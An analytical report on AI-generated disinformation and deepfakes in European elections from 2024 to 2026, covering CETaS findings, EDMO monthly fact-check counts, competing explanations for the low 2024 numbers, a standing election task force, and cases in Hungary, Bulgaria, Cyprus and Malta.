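Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, followed the European, French and British campaigns of June and July 2024. They found 11 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the European and French elections combined, and 16 in the British one, Europarabct reports. Because they counted only items that spread widely, they came closer than EDMO to measuring what people saw, but they left out chatbot answers and anything that circulated in small groups.

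The wording of the conclusion varies. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) states that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the results. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful impact on election results across 2024. The second wording is safer because failing to find an effect does not show that there was none.

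Stockwell gave two reasons for the lack of evidence. AI produced little misleading content compared with other sources, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message. Such fakes may deepen divisions without winning over undecided voters. He also described indirect harm. Some users could no longer tell whether election material was real, and a British candidate faced online abuse after people saw his edited profile picture and wrongly concluded that he did not exist.

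### Three explanations for the quiet

Canetta's suggestion of deterrence is plausible. A fake released on the eve of a vote is useful for only a few hours, and its makers may not bother if fact-checkers and platforms are watching for it. Vigilance did increase. In *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, a report on its work in the first half of 2024, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback called the Rapid Response System a key factor in its decision to step up monitoring.

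However, the known attackers did not act afraid. Hackers broke into the websites of the Czech and Polish news agencies in April and May, and on the Polish one they published a false report that Prime Minister Donald Tusk was mobilising people to go to Ukraine. The Russian campaign Doppelganger continued through June, when more than 1,200 posts on X that fitted its pattern drew over 4 million views. Websites known for disinformation published most about the election in the two weeks before the vote and on the voting days. The operators of one pro-Russian campaign evidently took fact-checkers seriously, but responded by trying to overwhelm them, sending false material to some 800 fact-checking organisations and newsrooms.

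Croatia also fits this explanation poorly. Fact-checkers there caught few of the AI items and the platforms labelled none, yet no AI-made equivalent of the Slovak phone call appeared. Deterrence in the last days before the vote also cannot explain why the AI share had been no higher than about 5% in the preceding months. Direct evidence could come from the attackers. The FBI and several media outlets have examined internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind many such operations. Canetta's case would be much stronger if documents like these recorded a plan for a late fake that its makers dropped for fear of exposure, but he cited no such evidence.

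EDMO attributed the low count to weak technology, which better explains why it was low over many months. At an event described in EDMO's *Generative AI and disinformation in 2024 elections*, Brautović said the Croatian fakes were generally poor and that informed users could recognise them. In *Generative AI Use and Disinformation During the Croatian Presidential Elections 2024-25*, Roško, Grkeš and Brautović again found mainly "cheapfakes", crude manipulations made with some help from AI.

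Poor technology cannot explain why nobody released a convincing fake phone call in June, because the task force had warned that average users could not easily tell a cloned voice from a real one. AI-generated still images were also good enough for Lega's advertisements. If technology was the main obstacle, the number of fakes should grow as the tools improve, even where vigilance stays the same. AI-generated content did make up a larger share of the disinformation EDMO tracked after 2024, but a higher count alone would not show that the fakes influenced voters.

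The third possibility is that people had overstated the threat from the start. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, found that AI-enabled disinformation campaigns were both less common and less effective than widely expected. In July, Table.Media's *Disinformation* (2024) also suggested that the fears before the European vote had been exaggerated. The strongest argument for this view is that deception was already easy without AI. After the March attack on a concert hall near Moscow, which gave rise to the Danilov deepfake, one post on X simply asserted that Ukraine was responsible. It gained more than 3.4 million views, and the platform took no visible action.

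This criticism of the task force is only partly fair, since it had predicted low numbers. It may have overestimated the damage from a single well-timed fake, but the 2024 election did not test that. If each of the 27 national campaigns had an independent 5% chance of a case like Slovakia's, the probability of seeing none would be 0.95^27, or about 25%. With a 10% chance in each country, it would still be about 6%. The absence of such a case in June 2024 is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but the risk could still have been high enough to justify keeping experts on call for a week.

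Researchers could test whether such a fake changes votes only if many people heard one shortly before voting and the same voters were surveyed before and after. Without such a test, the evidence suggests that the count was low because the tools were weak and easier alternatives were available. Luck and deterrence are equally good explanations for the absence of a late audio fake.

### Canetta's warning about repetition

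Canetta wrote that the battle had been won but that, despite the quiet final week, the "attrition war" was far from over. He said false stories about Ukraine, migrants, climate change and the pandemic had distorted many people's perceptions for years, and that domestic actors had almost always been involved alongside foreign ones. He asked how different Europe might look if governments and the media had given disinformation as much attention over the previous five years as they had in the last few months.

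EDMO took the same position in its assessment of the Rapid Response System, where it compared disinformation to drops of water wearing away a rock. It considered the impact of years of false narratives on public opinion "quite clear" in the election. This was the closest EDMO came to claiming an effect on the vote, and it offered no measurement to support it. A gradual effect is also harder to isolate than the effect of one recording, because almost everyone has encountered the stories in some form, leaving few unexposed people for comparison.

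If Canetta is right about repetition, a rapid channel to the platforms and a week with experts on call can help only a little. The most important uses of AI might then be routine ones, such as translating articles, writing comments and repeatedly illustrating the same story.

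## EDMO's count of AI-made fakes after the election, July 2024 to late 2026

After the election, AI-made fakes took up a growing part of fact-checkers' work. In October 2025, 210 of the 1,722 fact-checks EDMO collected concerned AI content, a record monthly share of 12% (EDMO, *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles*, 2025). EDMO linked the increase to the AI programs that companies had launched during the year, and expected it to continue.

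The share rose to another record in December, when 252 of 1,605 fact-checks (16%) concerned AI. EDMO put AI in the title of its monthly brief for three months running, including November's *Pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025) and December's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026). The next two briefs, listed in BECID's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 60 is out* on the Baltic hub's website, led with international crises and the Olympics instead.

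The share had fallen to about 11% by May 2026. It rose to 15% in June, dropped again in August and returned to 15% in September. The table compares four of these months with May and June 2024.

| Month | Organisations replying | Fact-checks | On AI content | AI share | AI fact-checks per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 34 | 1,643 | 59 | 3.6% | 1.7 |
| June 2024 | 34 | 1,750 | 67 | 3.8% | 2.0 |
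| October 2025 | 32 | 1,722 | 210 | 12.2% | 6.6 |
| December 2025 | 38 | 1,605 | 252 | 15.7% | 6.6 |
| June 2026 | 32 | 1,361 | 210 | 15.4% | 6.6 |
| September 2026 | 35 | 1,525 | 235 | 15.4% | 6.7 |

The share of fact-checks that dealt with AI-generated disinformation was 4.4 times as high in December 2025 as in May 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2026, the share quadrupled because the number of these fact-checks tripled while the number on everything else fell by about a third.

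The last column suggests that most of the growth was over by October 2025. Replies from six additional organisations contributed a good deal to the December record. June 2026 had as many AI fact-checks as October, and their share was higher only because the total number of fact-checks had fallen. One possible reason for the plateau is that newsrooms had reached their limit. Fact-checkers gain little from debunking another invented animal rescue when they have already covered many like it, so the number of fakes online could have kept growing after the number of articles about them levelled off.

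### How far the figures are comparable

EDMO still collects the numbers by questionnaire. In an interview with the EESC, an EU advisory body, EDMO said it surveyed 55 organisations each month, from all the member states and Norway. In July 2026, after 60 editions, it replaced the briefs with longer Monthly Reports. *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), the first of these, reports that the questionnaire now goes to more than 70 organisations, including some outside the EU. The AI count still covers only the EU and Norway, so the expansion should not have affected it.

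Changes in who replied to the survey cannot plausibly explain the rise either. If AI had accounted for the same share of fact-checks in December 2025 as in May 2024, about 58 of that month's 1,605 would have been on AI. New respondents would have had to supply most of the other 194 AI fact-checks.

Fact-checkers may no longer mean the same thing by AI content as they did in 2024. In the October 2025 brief EDMO counted articles that dealt with the use of AI in disinformation, and in 2026 it wrote of content created or manipulated with AI. Either phrase could cover a wholly invented video or a real one with a cloned voice. The October brief, like those of 2024, gives no rule for doubtful cases. By 2025 fact-checkers had also had another year of practice at spotting AI images, and may have reported as AI some items that they would have called just fake in 2024. But the best fakes had become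 harder to recognise, and AI-written text still left few traces. The rise is too large to be only a change in labelling, but the data are not precise enough to call it "fourfold".

### Slop, storms and football fans

EDMO attributes much of the new material to "AI slop", which people make in bulk to attract attention and profit from it. Its examples from October 2025 include videos of people and animals saving babies from danger. Other examples depicted real events that few people had filmed, such as the theft at the Louvre and Hurricane Melissa. Fraudsters also used AI to make their offers look credible.

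People also used AI to illustrate older political stories. In one October video, supposed Polish soldiers claimed that the drones that entered Poland's airspace in September were Ukrainian. Another showed a French police officer performing an Islamic prayer in the Paris metro, and a third showed young people criticising Germany's migration policy.

The mix was similar in 2026. In June, people made AI videos of women at the football World Cup, many of them sexualised, and others altered match commentary to insert racist remarks. In September, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), AI images and videos of Ukrainians being forced into the army went viral in many countries. A fabricated scene showed a large crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb airport, and a viral fake image showed Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wearing a Palestinian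 flag at the UN. Sweden held a general election that month, but EDMO's account of the AI fakes does not mention it.

These fakes appear to have reached more people than those of 2024. EDMO's lists of the most widely circulated false stories for October 2025, June 2026 and September 2026 contain 14 entries. Five are AI-generated, and two more mix AI with misleading or out-of-context material. In its 2024 briefs, EDMO identified only two of 21 stories as deepfakes. The lists still rest on fact-checkers' impressions, and the 2026 lists cover more countries. None of the seven stories involving AI concerned an election, so even a large audience would be weak evidence that they influenced votes.

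EDMO attributes the growth to better tools, wider adoption by people who already spread disinformation, and money. Social media platforms pay some users according to the attention their posts attract, and EDMO believes the platforms' algorithms favour violent and emotional content. Paolo Cesarini (2026), who chairs EDMO's Executive Board, also points to money in *Merchants of False Hopes and History Hackers*, tracing anti-migrant falsehoods and a synthetic doctor selling prostate supplements on YouTube to a single business model. EDMO also argues that far-right parties and foreign powers benefit from each other's stories. It has not estimated how much of the AI content comes from political campaigns and how much from people who only want the income.

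### Was the technology too limited in 2024?

The later figures partly support EDMO's 2024 explanation that the limits of the technology were still holding AI disinformation back. The count rose as better tools came out. Videos also became prominent among EDMO's examples, which in 2024 had been mostly still images. The task force's ranking of AI techniques had implied that this would happen.

Yet the share fell in May and August 2026, when the tools had not become worse. Events explain some of these changes. EDMO thought the World Cup videos probably caused the June increase. In August, a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, pushed immigration to 22% of all fact-checks, compared with 14% in September. If most of the Ceuta stories did not involve AI, they would have reduced the AI share even if the number of AI fakes had stayed the same.

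"Limited technology" can also mean either that the fakes of 2024 were too crude to fool people or that they took too much effort to be worth making. The new material fits the second meaning better. One of the most widespread stories of October 2025 was an AI image of President Zelensky in platform shoes, which somebody with ordinary editing software could have made years earlier. AI makes such images quick and easy to produce, so a person who earns money from views can post dozens and see which one spreads.

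The later counts do not explain why no convincing fake phone call appeared in the last days before the European vote. A rise in AI-made football and disaster videos during ordinary months does not show whether vigilance deters an attack on the eve of an election.

### A standing task force

EDMO set up its 2024 task force for a single election. On 15 April 2026 it established a standing one, the Taskforce for Elections and Crisis-Related Disinformation. According to EDMO's *Safeguarding information integrity when vulnerabilities peak* (2026), the new task force has 19 members, four from the central project and one from each of the 15 hubs. Tommaso Canetta, the fact-checking coordinator who had warned of an "attrition war" after the European vote, chairs it. Mato Brautović, co-author of the study of AI fakes in Croatia, represents the hub for Croatia and Slovenia.

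Only five hubs attend the monthly meetings at a time, and the group changes every seven months. EDMO chose the first five because elections were due in Cyprus, Sweden, Latvia, Bulgaria and Romania before the end of 2026. EDMO can invite another hub if that hub's country faces a snap election or a crisis, and the task force can meet more often when necessary. The members also support the Rapid Response System, which is now part of the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation.

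The broader mandate reflects a view Canetta had already expressed in 2024. In the task force's June guidelines for the hubs, EDMO (2026) states that the most significant effects of disinformation often come from low-intensity campaigns that continue well beyond elections. Intense bursts during an election campaign can still affect voters' perceptions and trust in institutions.

EDMO's election work also contributes to a newer EU body, the European Centre for Democratic Resilience. In *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience launches the pilot phase* (2026), EDMO welcomed the centre's platform for outside organisations, which began its trial on 29 September. By late November, EDMO had published its own report, *Lessons Learned from Six National Elections*.

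### AI in the national elections of 2025 and 2026

*Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds* (Cesarini, 2026) compares the campaigns in Hungary, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Malta in the second quarter of 2026. It describes AI as a defining feature of all four, but its evidence shows that AI's role differed greatly.

Hungary had the most AI content. Its hub, HDMO, found large amounts of it on several platforms, spread mainly by networks aligned with Fidesz, the party of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. The hub also identified hundreds of TikTok accounts with a wide reach, all created in March and operating together, in which AI-generated characters attacked the opposition party Tisza. One character was a likeness of Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, who had supposedly taken a "truth serum". Agence Europe's *Hungary organises a round-table discussion with several online media platforms* (2026)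 reported in March that Orbán himself had shared AI-fuelled disinformation against a political opponent.

Much of the manipulative content in Hungary used cruder methods, such as adding false subtitles to real footage or altering its sound. People also used AI to exaggerate real events. After the Hungarian authorities seized Ukrainian cash and gold, for example, AI-manipulated images of the seizure circulated in six languages before the vote.

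Magyar became prime minister despite the AI campaign against him, which was much larger than the one in Slovakia in 2023. His win doesn't prove that the campaign failed to move any votes, since he might have done better without it, or the attacks might have helped him. But it is a reason to be cautious about attributing the Slovak result to the recordings just because the man in them lost.

In Malta, people mass-produced AI images and videos to ridicule the two main parties. In Cyprus, investigators found synthetic audio laid over video as part of a fairly conventional set of tricks, which included selective editing and real clips in a misleading order. In Bulgaria, AI played only a minor direct role, apart from a smear campaign against a woman journalist. The main problem there was coordinated posting. The hub BROD detected nearly 49,000 Telegram posts across 42 linked channels.

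Cesarini does not estimate how many votes any of this changed, and even the size of the audiences is uncertain. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives researchers data only on accounts above a certain number of followers. In Bulgaria, this limit excluded 291 posts about the election, which together had more than 12 million views.

Safeguards also became a campaign issue in Hungary. The day before the vote, the US House Judiciary Committee sent a letter accusing the Rapid Response System of censoring Orbán's supporters. Cesarini rejects the accusation. EDMO had warned after the 2024 election that removing posts without explanation would invite accusations of censorship.

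A small number of fakes can still attract a lot of attention. Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) summarises research on the Dutch election of October 2025, which found that AI content was fairly scarce but some deepfake posts received 23 times as much engagement as standard political posts. Engagement means reactions such as likes, comments and shares, including those from people who recognise a fake or want to mock it. The researchers concluded that the election remained fundamentally fair.

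In these accounts, the AI content mostly appeared over weeks, not all at once on the eve of the vote. The clearest last-minute deception in Cesarini's comparison came from Cyprus, where an advertising operation spread invented opinion-poll figures in the final days before the election on 24 May. He doesn't attribute the figures to AI.

The October 2026 newsletter that opens with Cesarini's *The Factory of Discord* (2026) links to a report from Iberifier, the hub for Spain and Portugal, on AI videos alleging postal voting fraud in an election on 29 November. Their creators used new tools to make a claim that the task force had found repeatedly in the 2023 elections.
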